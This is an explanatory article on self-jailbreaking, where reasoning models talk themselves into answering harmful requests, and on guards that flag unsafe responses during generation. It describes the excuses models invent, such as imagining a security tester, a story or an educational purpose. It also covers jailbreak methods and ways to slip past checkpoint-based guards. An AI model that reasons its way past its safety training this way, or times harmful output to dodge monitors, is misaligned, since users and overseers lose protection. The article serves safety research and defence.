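# Self-jailbreaking in language models and the early detection of unsafe responses

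## How a response is written and where a safety check can look

Developers want large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to help with almost everything, but not with harmful requests such as breaking into a stranger's network. The models write their answers a little at a time, so a second program can read an answer as it is written and stop it if it turns harmful. This approach is especially appealing for a failure that researchers call self-jailbreaking, in which a model's written reasoning identifies a request as harmful and then justifies complying. Because the reasoning comes before the answer, a check might catch the failure before the answer begins.

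### Tokens and prefixes

The pieces are tokens: short words, fragments of longer words, punctuation marks. The model starts from the prompt, which is the user's request together with whatever else the application supplies (earlier turns of the conversation, uploaded files, search results). From the prompt it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. The model then computes a fresh set of probabilities from the prompt plus that token, the software picks again, and the loop runs until it picks a token that marks the end. For a prompt *x* and a response of *T* tokens, the probability of the whole response is the product of the steps:

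$$P(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The loop never revises the tokens it has already written, so every response passes through a series of prefixes, where a prefix is the part written so far. A response of 400 tokens starts with the empty prefix, when only the prompt exists, then has a prefix of one token, then two, and so on up to the full 400.

Each prefix changes the probability of what follows. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, illustrate this with a user who asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. One model begins by saying that it can't help, while another begins with "Sure!" and promises instructions. A reader can guess from the first few words how each response will end.

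A guess based on a response's opening can be wrong. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) describes responses that open by declining and then explain anyway how people generally do what was asked about. It also gives the example "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could lead to a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure.

### Refusals, jailbreaks and reasoning traces

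A refusal is a response in which the model itself declines. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt written to get around that training, for example by wrapping the request in a role-play or splitting it into innocent-looking steps. A model can also give a harmful response without a jailbreak. Lenin and colleagues mention a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer drifts into a synthesis route after several paragraphs.

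Many current models also write a reasoning trace, which is text for their own use, before they begin the answer. The trace is made of tokens generated in the same loop, so it has prefixes too. The model then writes the answer conditioned on both the prompt and the trace. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, lets developers request a summary of the model's reasoning and blocks prompts that try to extract the reasoning in the response text, according to its documentation page *Refusals and fallback*. A company checking its own model can read the whole trace, while a customer who adds a separate check may have only a summary.

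The separate check is a guard, a classifier that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. When a guard stops a response, the result is a block, which differs from a refusal, where the model itself declines. The terms used in commercial systems can blur this distinction. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that when one of the company's classifiers intervenes, the developer's software receives a message with the stop reason "refusal", even though the model has not declined. When the model does decline, the refusal arrives as ordinary text with no special mark. A request that fails the input checks returns an error code instead. Google also reports blocks through separate fields that the caller's software has to inspect, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls that apply while a model is running.

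Anyone counting refusals has to distinguish them from blocks. A researcher who wants to count both has to check the text of responses for refusals and the stop reasons for blocks. Anthropic also lets developers have a blocked request rerun automatically on another Claude model. The user may then get an answer, and the block shows up only as a notice or a log entry.

### Before, after or during generation

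A prompt guard checks the request before the model generates a response. In some deployments it also checks other content. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company's checks cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and web search results, so content the user never typed can trigger them. A prompt guard is fast, and if it blocks a request, no harmful text is generated. But it can't check what the model would have written. In the Wi-Fi example, it has to give the same verdict for both models, although only one of them was going to comply. Mishra and colleagues point out that such a guard has to be defensive and reject any prompt that might draw a harmful response from at least one model.

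A full-response guard checks the response after the model has finished writing it. It has the prompt and every token of the response, so it can recognise a response that starts as a refusal and turns into a procedure halfway through. But most chat products stream their output token by token, so the user may have read the answer by the time the guard returns a verdict. The operator can hold the response back until the check is complete, but then the user has to wait with nothing to read. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) identifies this delay as the main drawback of judging complete outputs. The operator also pays to generate text that it then discards.

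A streaming guard acts during generation. *FreoStream* (2026) describes the simplest form. At every step, the guard takes the prompt, the earlier tokens and the newest token, labels the newest token safe or unsafe, and either lets the model continue or stops it. A streaming guard has more text to assess than a prompt guard and can act sooner than a full-response guard, but the rest of the response does not exist yet. Some streaming guards check only whether the text so far, called the prefix, is already harmful. Others, such as the one in *Predict, Don't React* (2026), forecast the prefix's risk by estimating whether its likely continuations will be harmful.

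Designers disagree about how often a guard should check a response. The guard that Lenin and colleagues built produces a probability after every token and stops the response if one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70. The first condition is meant to catch very short harmful answers and the second gradual drift. *SentGuard* (2026) argues against checking every token, on the grounds that sentence fragments carry too little meaning and produce unstable verdicts. Its guard checks whole sentences and releases each one only after it passes. Mishra and colleagues consider checking only at a handful of set points. This takes less computation, but an attacker who knows the schedule could delay the harmful part until after a checkpoint.

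All of these guards read text, whereas a probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes in producing each token. A developer can run a probe at any of the same moments. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) lists internal computations, along with prompts and outputs, among the things developers can monitor, and recommends layering several safeguards so that one catches what another misses. In practice, then, developers usually have to decide whether adding a streaming guard to a prompt guard catches enough to justify the interruptions, rather than which of the two to use.

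### Counting a guard's mistakes

Suppose a model has produced 1,000 responses, 40 of them harmful, and a guard has flagged 78. A 4% share of harmful responses is realistic for research data. Mishra and colleagues found 3.7% in their collection of 41,944 responses.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Safe | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

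Recall is the share of harmful responses that the guard catches, here 30 of 40, or 75%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 30 of 78, or 38%. The false positive rate is the share of safe responses that the guard flags, here 48 of 960, or 5%. This rate is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are wrong, which is 62%. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, here 0.51, and it is low whenever either of them is low.

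Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 942 in 1,000, or 94.2%. A guard that never flags anything would score higher, at 96%, because it would be right about all 960 safe responses, but it would miss every harmful one. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, show the same weakness of accuracy with two sets of 20 cases. A classifier's accuracy was 0.6 on both sets, but its precision fell from 0.6 on the set with ten positive cases to 0.33 on the set with five.

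Precision and F1 change with the share of harmful responses even when the guard stays the same. With recall still at 75% and the false positive rate at 5%, precision rises to 94% and F1 to 0.83 on a test set in which half the responses are harmful. If only one response in 1,000 is harmful, which may be nearer to everyday traffic, precision drops to about 1.5%, so roughly 66 of every 67 flags interrupt a safe response. The six English test sets that Lenin and colleagues use contain between 17% and 57% unsafe responses, so an F1 score from one of them can't be compared directly with one from a collection with 3.7%.

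These figures also depend on the threshold, the score above which the guard raises a flag. Two other measures cover all thresholds at once. Lowering the threshold from its maximum raises both recall and the false positive rate from 0 to 1, and AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the area under the plot of recall against the false positive rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful response scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect guard gives 1. AUPRC is the area under the plot of precision against recall. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of harmful cases, which is 0.04 in the table. An AUPRC of 0.40 would therefore be ten times the chance level there, but below chance on a test set where half the responses are harmful.

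*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) expresses both metrics in terms of averages over the same thresholds, one at the score of each harmful response. AUROC is 1 minus the average false positive rate at those thresholds, and AUPRC is the average precision. When the threshold is the lowest score among the 30 harmful responses that the guard caught, the false positive rate is 5%, which barely lowers AUROC, but precision is 38%, which lowers AUPRC a lot. A guard can therefore have an excellent AUROC even when most of the responses it flags are harmless.

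McDermott and colleagues proved that the rarity of positive cases is not a reason to prefer AUPRC to AUROC, although many researchers, including Saito and Rehmsmeier, conclude that precision-recall measures are better when positives are rare. AUROC weights every corrected ranking mistake equally, while AUPRC gives more weight to corrections near the top of the ranking. AUPRC therefore suits a guard that interrupts people, because such a guard has to run at a high threshold and users encounter its errors on high-scoring responses. It is much less suited to a guard against, say, help with biological weapons, where a single miss could do far more harm than many interruptions and the harmful responses that matter most are the ones that scored low.

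Streaming adds two complications that none of these measures handles by itself. First, a guard that checks every token has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each check had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and the checks were independent, a safe response of 400 tokens would set one off about a third of the time. Neighbouring scores tend to move together, so the real figure would be lower, but a per-token rate still can't be read as a per-response rate. Second, the guard may fire too late. The table counts a harmful response as caught whether the guard fired on the third token or the last, while Lenin and colleagues treat firing after the user has seen the harmful part as a separate kind of error.

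A streaming guard is useful only if it can predict an unsafe response from its prefix early and reliably enough to act on the prediction. Early enough means before the harmful content reaches the user or, in a reasoning model, perhaps before the answer begins. To be reliable enough, the guard must respond to what the model is writing, not merely to an alarming prompt, and must let most legitimate requests through.

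## What self-jailbreaking is and how it happens

In October 2025, two research teams reported that models can use their reasoning to justify harmful answers. Both called this self-jailbreaking, but they defined it differently, and their figures for how common it is are far apart. Developers had hoped that reasoning would make models safer, because a model that thinks before it answers has a chance to notice that it shouldn't answer. Some developers train models to reason about written safety principles before answering. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) lists Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment as prominent examples.

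### Two definitions

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) define the term as a model using its own reasoning to get around its safety training and help with a malicious request, when the user hasn't tried to jailbreak or deceive it. In one of their examples, the user asks for a strategy for stealing customers' credit card details from a shop. The model's reasoning identifies this as a serious crime, but then raises the possibility that the user is a security professional testing defences, and the model writes the plan even though the prompt didn't mention security testing.

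*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines self-jailbreaking by the model's reasoning instead of the user's prompt. The model must first recognise the harm, then override that judgment later in its reasoning, and finally give an unsafe answer. This definition includes cases where the user attempts a jailbreak. The paper's prompts come from WildJailbreak, which includes many adversarial prompts, so in some cases the user has already supplied a cover story.

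Some cases therefore meet only one of the definitions. If a user presents a request for malware as role-play, and the model notes the danger but decides that the role-play makes it acceptable, only Mao and colleagues would count it as self-jailbreaking. If a user asks for the malware outright, and the model assumes that it's for a novel without remarking on the harm, Mao and colleagues would call this a failure to notice the harm. Yong and Bach seem to count some cases like this, since they found explicit recognition of the harm in more than 85% of their self-jailbreaking cases, but not in all of them.

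An excuse for a harmful request, such as "maybe it's for a story", can work as a jailbreak whether the user writes it, as in an ordinary jailbreak, or a model does. Yong and Bach took self-jailbreaking sentences from the traces of one reasoning model, s1.1-7B, and added them to harmful prompts. The combined prompts got past the safety training of both the Qwen model that s1.1-7B is based on and models from other families.

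Self-jailbreaking also differs from forgetting. Earlier researchers found that fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new data) can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data are harmless. The usual explanation is that the new training overwrites the parts of the model that its safety behaviour depends on. To test this, Yong and Bach showed reasoning models a set of harmful prompts and asked them to label each one safe or unsafe. The models labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe, so they could still recognise harmful prompts even though they no longer reliably refused them.

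### How often it happens after harmless training

Yong and Bach tested nine open-weight reasoning models (models whose parameters anyone can download), with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Their developers had trained them to reason about mathematics, science or code. Some developers used worked examples, some used reinforcement learning (the model tries problems and receives a reward for good answers), and some used both. None of the training material was related to crime or deception.

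The test was StrongREJECT, a set of 313 plainly harmful prompts on subjects such as hate, non-violent crime and illegal goods. Each model reasoned for 500 tokens and then answered. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, scored only the answer, not the reasoning trace, on a scale from 1 (no useful help) to 5 (detailed and highly actionable help). Any score above 1 counted as a successful attack, although these prompts contain no attack in the usual sense. The bar for success was low, because a score of 2 requires only one non-trivial detail in a mostly unhelpful answer.

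Attack success rates were below 5% before the reasoning training and between 60% and 95% after it. GPT-5 marked each self-jailbreaking sentence in the traces, meaning each sentence in which the model reasoned its way to helping. Yong and Bach checked these labels against 250 traces that they had labelled by hand, containing nearly 8,300 sentences. GPT-5 identified traces with any self-jailbreaking at a precision of 93.9% and a recall of 93.0%. Self-jailbreaking sentences appeared in 20% to 60% of the successful attacks, depending on the model.

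Between 40% and 80% of the unsafe answers have no self-jailbreaking sentence in the trace. Yong and Bach acknowledge that other mechanisms may be involved in those cases. A guard that checked only for rationalisations would miss these answers.

The excuses had no obvious source in the training data. The developers of s1.1 trained it on only about 1,000 science and puzzle problems. Yong and Bach searched this data for phrases common in self-jailbreaking, such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical", and found none. They also sorted 100 self-jailbreaking traces from five models by the kind of excuse. The most common were assuming that the user means well, treating the situation as hypothetical, and pointing to some good that an answer might do. Others included guesses about legal exceptions, educational purposes and fictional settings.

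Not every reasoning model fails this often. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, ran StrongREJECT on two of the same models, which DeepSeek had made by training smaller models to imitate its large reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. These two models gave unsafe answers to about 60% and 49% of the prompts. Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, did so for about 5%, although Mao and colleagues measured nearly 14% with a different set-up. So the ability to reason does not by itself produce the failure rates that Yong and Bach found. Yong and Bach's explanation is that developers of open models often train for reasoning alone and don't check whether the original safety behaviour has survived.

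### What changes inside the model

Yong and Bach also looked for an explanation in the activations at each of the model's layers. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in the activations, so that moving them along this direction makes the concept more or less prominent. Yong and Bach examined the directions for compliance and perceived harmfulness.

To find the compliance direction, Yong and Bach gave a model 100 questions from XSTest, a test made for measuring over-refusal, with questions such as how to kill a Python process. They asked the questions under five pairs of opposing instructions. One instruction in a pair told the model always to help, while the other told it always to decline. They kept only the responses that followed the instruction, averaged the activations over the response tokens, and took the difference between the two averages. At layer *l*,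 with a bar marking an average, this gives

$$v_l = \bar{h}_l^{\,\text{help}} - \bar{h}_l^{\,\text{decline}}$$

They built the perceived-harmfulness direction in the same way, but asked the model to classify each question as safe or unsafe and used instructions that pushed it towards one verdict or the other. Both directions came from the original Qwen model, because it followed the opposing instructions better than s1.1-7B did. To measure how strongly a concept is present at a given token, they projected the token's activation $h_l$ onto the direction:

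$$s_l = \frac{\langle h_l, v_l \rangle}{\lVert V \rVert}$$

Here *V* is all the layers' direction vectors joined into one, and dividing by its length makes the scores comparable between layers.

The two directions were nearly independent, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 (identical directions would have 1 and unrelated ones 0). They also had different effects when Yong and Bach asked the model to judge whether a harmful request could cause harm. Pushing the model's activations away from compliance made it decline to judge the request, while pushing them away from perceived harmfulness made it answer that the request was safe.

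Yong and Bach measured each model's compliance score at the last token of harmful StrongREJECT prompts. The original Qwen model had a strongly negative score, and s1.1-7B had a clearly higher one, which they describe as strongly positive. The reasoning model was therefore already inclined to comply before it began its trace, so it is unclear how much the trace affects whether it complies.

Yong and Bach then tracked the scores sentence by sentence. In the trace they examine most closely, a user asks how to create a website that promotes white supremacy. The model first breaks the task into steps and considers domain names and hosting. In the sixth sentence, it notes that promoting hate is illegal in many places. In the next, it suggests a mock website for educational purposes. Later it supposes that the user is curious, is writing a story, or is a student of extremism. It twice writes that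 it should be careful. The answer opens by calling such a site illegal and unethical, then gives step-by-step instructions for a "mock" version.

Around the excuses, the compliance score tended to rise and the perceived-harmfulness score to fall. The model might have been drifting towards an answer anyway, so Yong and Bach ran a controlled comparison on 102 cases they had checked by hand. Whenever GPT-5 marked a sentence as self-jailbreaking, they paused the model and had it rewrite the sentence until GPT-5 no longer marked it, keeping everything before that sentence the same. The original sentences raised compliance by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9, whereas the replacements changed these scores by only -0.2 and 0.1.

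The comparison is good evidence that the excuses change the model's internal state, but weaker evidence about its answers, because it compares scores and not how often the model went on to refuse. The level of the perceived-harmfulness score is also hard to interpret. Both models seemed to represent the StrongREJECT prompts as safe before reasoning when Yong and Bach computed the direction from response tokens, but as unsafe when they computed it from prompt tokens. The score dropped at self-jailbreaking sentences in both cases, so its changes are more trustworthy than its starting level.

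The steering test comes closer to the outcome. Right after a self-jailbreaking sentence, Yong and Bach began adding a multiple of the perceived-harmfulness direction to the activations at every layer:

$$h_l \leftarrow h_l + \alpha_l v_l$$

Without steering, about 90% of the answers scored 3, meaning they gave an accurate outline with some specific details. In the version published at the machine learning conference ICLR, Yong and Bach (2026) show that refusals become more common as the steering strength increases from 0.1 to 0.35. Pushing the activations away from compliance had a similar effect. In the white supremacy example, the steered model reconsidered who might be asking and refused.

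In s1.1-7B, a prefix that contains a rationalisation carries a high risk of an unsafe response, but the model could still refuse after producing one, which is useful for early detection. The test is weaker as an explanation of why the model complied in the first place, because making any request look more harmful would probably produce more refusals, whatever had caused the compliance. Most of this internal analysis also concerns one model with seven billion parameters.

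### Recognising the harm and answering anyway

Mao and colleagues divided each trace into three stages. In the risk awareness stage, the model judges whether the request is dangerous. In the risk analysis stage, it considers what the user wants and how serious the danger is. In the response strategy stage, it plans the answer. In their example, a user asks for instructions to build a bomb. The model identifies the danger, suggests that the user could be a student, and then decides to answer.

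They ran 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak through several reasoning models. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, classified the final responses as safe or unsafe, and another language model judged whether the reasoning trace had identified the risk. Nearly 80% of the unsafe responses they analysed came after the model had recognised the harm (93.7% for DeepSeek-R1). They attributed the remaining cases to harm misidentification, in which the model did not recognise the harm.

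They then sorted the self-jailbreaking cases by what the model did with its own warning:

- In benign reframing, the model reinterprets the user's intention as harmless, for example as educational. This accounted for 37% to 41% of the cases across five models.
- In the type they call warning, the model assumes that a disclaimer makes the answer acceptable. This was the largest group in every model, at 57% to 59%.
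- Logical fallacies, in which a contradictory or convoluted prompt confuses the model into answering, made up 2% to 5%.

Two human experts agreed fairly well with the automated labels, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.85 for the self-jailbreaking categories. This agreement doesn't show that the responses were dangerous, and several of the printed examples are mild. In one, a user plans to steal beer kegs from a delivery truck and asks how heavy they are. The model lists cheap and legal ways to enjoy beer, but also mentions that a full keg weighs 160 to 170 pounds. In the example of a logical fallacy, the model declines to type a racial slur even to disarm a nuclear bomb. Any substantive answer to a prompt that deserves a refusal counts as a failure under the automated labelling instructions, with or without a warning. A model that notices a risk and gives a cautious partial answer therefore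 ends up in the same category as one that gives a working plan.

### Why the two shares differ

Yong and Bach found self-jailbreaking in 20% to 60% of unsafe answers, while Mao and colleagues found it in nearly 80%, and in over 90% for one model. Much of the gap probably comes from Mao and colleagues' warning category. Yong and Bach looked for sentences that justify helping, and told GPT-5 not to mark sentences in which the model only works on a solution. A trace that mentions the law, adds a disclaimer and continues may contain no justification. Without its warning cases, DeepSeek-R1's share falls from 93.7% to about 40%, in the middle of Yong and Bach's range. This correction is rough, because some traces with a warning also contain a justification.

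The prompts also differ. StrongREJECT's prompts are blunt, while adversarial prompts often give the model a role or story it can use to explain away the danger. Yong and Bach also studied mostly small models that had just undergone reasoning training, and limited their reasoning to 500 tokens. A higher limit gives a model more opportunities to mention a risk, and Mao and colleagues use that mention to distinguish self-jailbreaking from a failure to notice the risk. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

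Neither figure is the share of unsafe answers that would disappear if the model stopped arguing with itself. Mao and colleagues ran a test that bears on this, using three Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched off. With reasoning on, the share of harmful answers to 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts was higher in all three:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35.4% | 41.4% |
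| Qwen3-14B | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.9% | 41.5% |

Switching the reasoning off removed between 9% and 26% of the unsafe answers. Reasoning therefore made the models less safe, as self-jailbreaking would predict, but if most unsafe answers occurred only because the model had reasoned its way into them, switching it off should have removed most of them. This doesn't refute the explanation, because a model may fail for other reasons when it answers without reasoning. But it does suggest that in many traces the model would have complied even without the rationalisation.

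### Where the excuse comes in the trace

The examples suggest a tidy sequence of recognition, excuse and compliance. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked how often traces look like this near the point where the harm begins. It used 1,018 traces from four open-weight models, all labelled harmful or partially harmful in an earlier dataset, ReasoningShield. The prompts included both plain requests and attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, then gave each of the 56,931 sentences one of 16 labels, guided by human-labelled examples. One label, refusal suppression, covers the core of self-jailbreaking, where the model recognises that it should refuse but continues anyway. Others cover excuses about the user's intentions and disclaimers attached to harmful content.

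Kakkar and colleagues located the first sentence in each trace that carries out part of the harmful task, such as dividing it into steps or supplying technical details. They then looked at the five sentences before it. In 70% of the traces that reached such a point, those five sentences contained neither caution nor an excuse. Excuses or similar moves came before the harmful part in about 25% of the traces from an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, compared with 16% of those from OpenThinker-7B.

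Some of that 70% of traces may still contain self-jailbreaking, because a model can recognise the harm more than five sentences earlier, or after it has started. In Yong and Bach's white supremacy example, the model sets out to break down the task in its third sentence and doesn't mention the law until its sixth. The HarmThoughts method might well count that trace as going straight to harm, although the excuses that follow make it a clear case of self-jailbreaking. A guard that raised the alarm only after an excuse appeared would often be late.

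Kakkar and colleagues label a sentence such as "This activity is illegal" as risk acknowledgement if a refusal follows, and as performative safety if harmful help follows. A guard that reads an unfinished trace doesn't yet have the text that follows, so it has to use the earlier text or the model's activations to predict whether the model will refuse or give harmful help.

The follow-up studies from 2026 use models from much the same generation as the original studies did. HarmThoughts covers OpenThinker-7B, QwQ-32B and two DeepSeek-R1 models, and Self-ReSET covers two DeepSeek-R1 descendants and Qwen3-8B. All are open-weight models far less capable than the strongest systems of late 2026. Kakkar and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to closed models, whose developers may have included much more safety material in reasoning training.

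### Training models not to do it

Yong and Bach's remedy is to add a little safety reasoning to the training data. STAR-1, a dataset of 1,000 examples, pairs harmful requests with a model's reasoning about the kind of harm, the relevant policy and why it should refuse. Yong and Bach added just 50 of these examples to the 1,000 science and puzzle problems used to train s1.1-7B, then retrained it from the original Qwen model. Its attack success rate on StrongREJECT fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, with no loss on tests of mathematics and graduate-level science. A similar experiment with a Llama model lowered the rate from 81.7% to 8.1%.

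The protection was weaker against deliberate attacks. On WildJailbreak, the retrained Qwen-based model still gave unsafe answers to 19.7% of prompts and the Llama-based one to 24.6%. More data of the same kind hardly helped. Training on all of STAR-1 still resulted in unsafe answers to 21.4% of prompts. Yong and Bach conclude that the safety examples need to include adversarial prompts.

About 37% of the traces behind the retrained model's safe responses still contained self-jailbreaking. The model would suggest that the user might be curious or working in education, and then refuse anyway. Yong and Bach attribute the improvement to a lower compliance score, meaning that the excuses no longer moved the model as far toward complying. A guard that flagged every self-jailbreaking sentence would therefore stop more than a third of this model's safe responses to harmful prompts. Users would lose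 little, because those prompts deserved a refusal anyway, but the example shows that self-jailbreaking sentences can be a much weaker predictor of harm in one model than in another.

Mao and colleagues propose Chain-of-Guardrail, a method that corrects only the faulty part of a trace. The model first responds to a harmful prompt. An automated step then divides the trace into the three stages and identifies the type of self-jailbreaking, if any. Next, the model repairs its own trace in one of two ways. In Safety Recomposition, it keeps the original recognition of the risk but rewrites the analysis and the response strategy so that they lead to a refusal. In Safety Backtrack, it keeps the whole flawed trace and appends a self-check that finds and corrects the mistake. The roughly 14,000 repaired traces become training data.

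For Safety Backtrack, Mao and colleagues compute the training error only on the self-check and the final response, because a model that learned to reproduce the whole repaired trace would also learn the bad reasoning at the start. When they trained Qwen3-8B without this restriction, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 22.4% instead of 8.0%.

The results for Qwen3-32B show how the targeted repair improves on two earlier kinds of training. STAR-1 here means fine-tuning the finished reasoning model on the full dataset, while SafeKey strengthens the model's internal safety signals when the model judges the request. GPQA-Diamond tests graduate-level science, and AIME 2024 tests competition mathematics.

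| Training | Attack success, average of five tests | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Accuracy, average of four reasoning tests | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 39.8% | 35.2% | 85.8% | 65.7% | 81.7% |
| Safety Recomposition | 6.1% | 3.2% | 84.9% | 62.4% | 82.1% |
| Safety Backtrack | 9.9% | 8.8% | 83.6% | 61.6% | 77.1% |
| SafeKey | 9.6% | 7.3% | 75.0% | 54.3% | 71.7% |
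| STAR-1 | 14.9% | 16.8% | 77.0% | 54.6% | 72.9% |

Safety Recomposition did better on both averages, and its advantage over SafeKey was much larger in reasoning than in safety. SafeKey did better against PAIR, an automated attack that rewrites harmful prompts, which succeeded 10.4% of the time against SafeKey and 17.1% against Safety Recomposition. Qwen3-32B lost almost nine points of reasoning accuracy after training on STAR-1, but Yong and Bach used only 50 examples from STAR-1 and measured no loss in their model. The models and tests differ, but mixing a few safety examples into the reasoning training may reduce accuracy less than adding many afterwards. Neither team's tests of these remedies show whether the safer models also refuse more legitimate requests.

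Zhang and colleagues extend this repair by training a model to recover from its own mistakes as it makes them. During Self-ReSET training, a streaming guard labels every token of the model's reasoning. If it labels two tokens in a row unsafe, the training program cuts the trace at the first unsafe token and stores the prefix. Later the model has to continue from that prefix. It earns a reward if it reaches a safe answer to a harmful prompt, or a safe and helpful answer to a harmless one. The store holds a limited number of prefixes and discards the oldest, so the model practises on mistakes like those it currently makes.

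On adversarial WildJailbreak prompts, this training raised the share of safe responses from 48.1% to 91.3% for the smaller Qwen-based model derived from DeepSeek-R1, and from 56.0% to 95.1% for Qwen3-8B. The same reinforcement learning without stored prefixes raised it to 70.5% and 82.8%, respectively. All three models that Zhang and colleagues trained kept their mathematical ability and still answered at least 96% of the harmless questions in XSTest.

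The remaining weakness is reasoning that goes wrong gradually. Zhang and colleagues tested the two DeepSeek-R1 descendants on H-CoT, an attack that supplies ready-made reasoning that makes the request seem less serious than it is. Before the training, neither model gave any safe responses. Afterwards, 23.5% and 37% of their responses were safe, far more than with any other method in the comparison, but still a minority.

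## What is being predicted: a harmful prompt, a harmful response or a risky prefix

In self-jailbreaking, the request is harmful from the start, the model's reasoning turns towards compliance partway through, and the dangerous text usually comes last. "Unsafe intent" could refer to the user's aim, the direction of the model's reasoning, or harm already written. Developers have to decide which of these a guard should predict, because a guard that predicts one well can be poor at predicting the others.

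### Aim, course and harm already written

The user's aim is the hardest to establish, because a classifier has only the user's words as evidence. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) describe two prompts that ask for the same details about igniting a firework material from a distance. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the slightly blunter one. The researchers sort prompts into benign, malicious and dual-use. A dual-use request seems legitimate, but a detailed answer could do harm. They concede that intent is fairly subjective and that their classifier labels some arguably dual-use prompts as malicious.

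They judge the output instead. In the training method they used for GPT-5, the reward for a response is *h* × *s*, where *h* scores its helpfulness and *s* its safety, both from 0 to 1. A clearly unsafe response gets no reward, however helpful it is. In a controlled comparison with a model trained to refuse based on the user's intent, this method made responses to dual-use prompts safer and left safety on malicious prompts about the same. Intent still matters when the user states it. If someone announces a plan to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

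Harm is easier to judge once it has been written, because the evidence is in the text. Lenin and colleagues built a token-by-token guard to detect this kind of harm. They call the point where the harm begins the "onset", and they label each response by its content, regardless of the prompt. A model can respond safely to a request for arson techniques by refusing or by explaining how investigators examine fires. It can also respond harmfully to an innocent question by volunteering dangerous information. In their main training set, 55% of the responses come from the harmful part of the prompt collection, but only 30% of all responses are unsafe.

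The course the model is on is what it will probably write next. *Predict, Don't React* gives the example of a response that begins "To build a bomb, first you must". It contains no instructions yet, so a guard that looks for harm already written may pass it. A guard that forecasts should give it a high score if most of the likely continuations are harmful. This kind of "intent" is a probability over texts the model hasn't written yet, so it doesn't require the model to want anything.

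### One prompt, seven models

Mishra and colleagues give the difference between prompts and responses a simple notation. A model *m* answers a prompt *p* with a response $r_m$. The prompt label $y_p$ is 1 if the dataset that supplied the prompt calls it malicious, and 0 otherwise. The interaction label *y* is 1 if the response complies with a malicious intent, and 0 otherwise. A prompt guard $C_p$ tries to predict the prompt label, and a guard that also reads the response, $C_{pr}$, tries to predict the interaction label:

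$$C_p(p) \approx y_p, \qquad C_{pr}(p, r_m) \approx y$$

The label $y_p$ records prompt harmfulness and is the same for every model, while *y* records interaction safety and can differ depending on which model answers. For a guard that reads an unfinished response, Mishra and colleagues write $r_m^{\le k}$ for the first *k* tokens. The guard receives only the prompt at *k* = 0 and the whole response at *k* = $|r_m|$.

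To find out how much the two labels differ, they gave the same 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a Google model, labelled the responses. It gave no clear label for 56 of them. Of the remaining 41,944 prompt-response pairs, it labelled 1,535 (3.66%) harmful.

The models failed on different prompts. Of the 6,000 prompts, 509 drew a harmful response from at least one model. Exactly one model failed on 159 of those, and all seven failed on only 18. Models from the same family shared some weaknesses. On 43 prompts, all three Gemma models failed and none of the others did. Larger models were not consistently safer. The larger Qwen and Llama models gave fewer harmful responses than the smaller ones in their families, but the largest Gemma model had the highest rate of all seven, at 6.2%, compared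 with 1.5% for the safest Qwen model.

The gap between two models can be much wider than that. *ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on the 550 harmful questions from the CatQA test and used three other language models to judge the responses. All three judges agreed that 256 of the responses from Llama-3.1-8B were harmful, but only 9 of those from Qwen3-8B. A prompt guard that blocked all 550 questions would therefore prevent many harmful responses from the Llama model but almost none from the Qwen model.

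### Why the labels agree so little

In the corpus that Mishra and colleagues built, the prompt label and the interaction label agree on 50.46% of pairs. Cohen's kappa measures how far this exceeds the agreement expected by chance. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the chance agreement,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. About 53% of the prompts have a malicious label and 3.66% of the responses are harmful. If the two labels were unrelated, they would both be positive for 0.53 × 0.0366 of the pairs, or 1.9%, and both negative for 0.47 × 0.9634, or 45.3%. Chance agreement is therefore about 47%, and

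$$\kappa \approx \frac{0.505 - 0.472}{1 - 0.472} \approx 0.06$$

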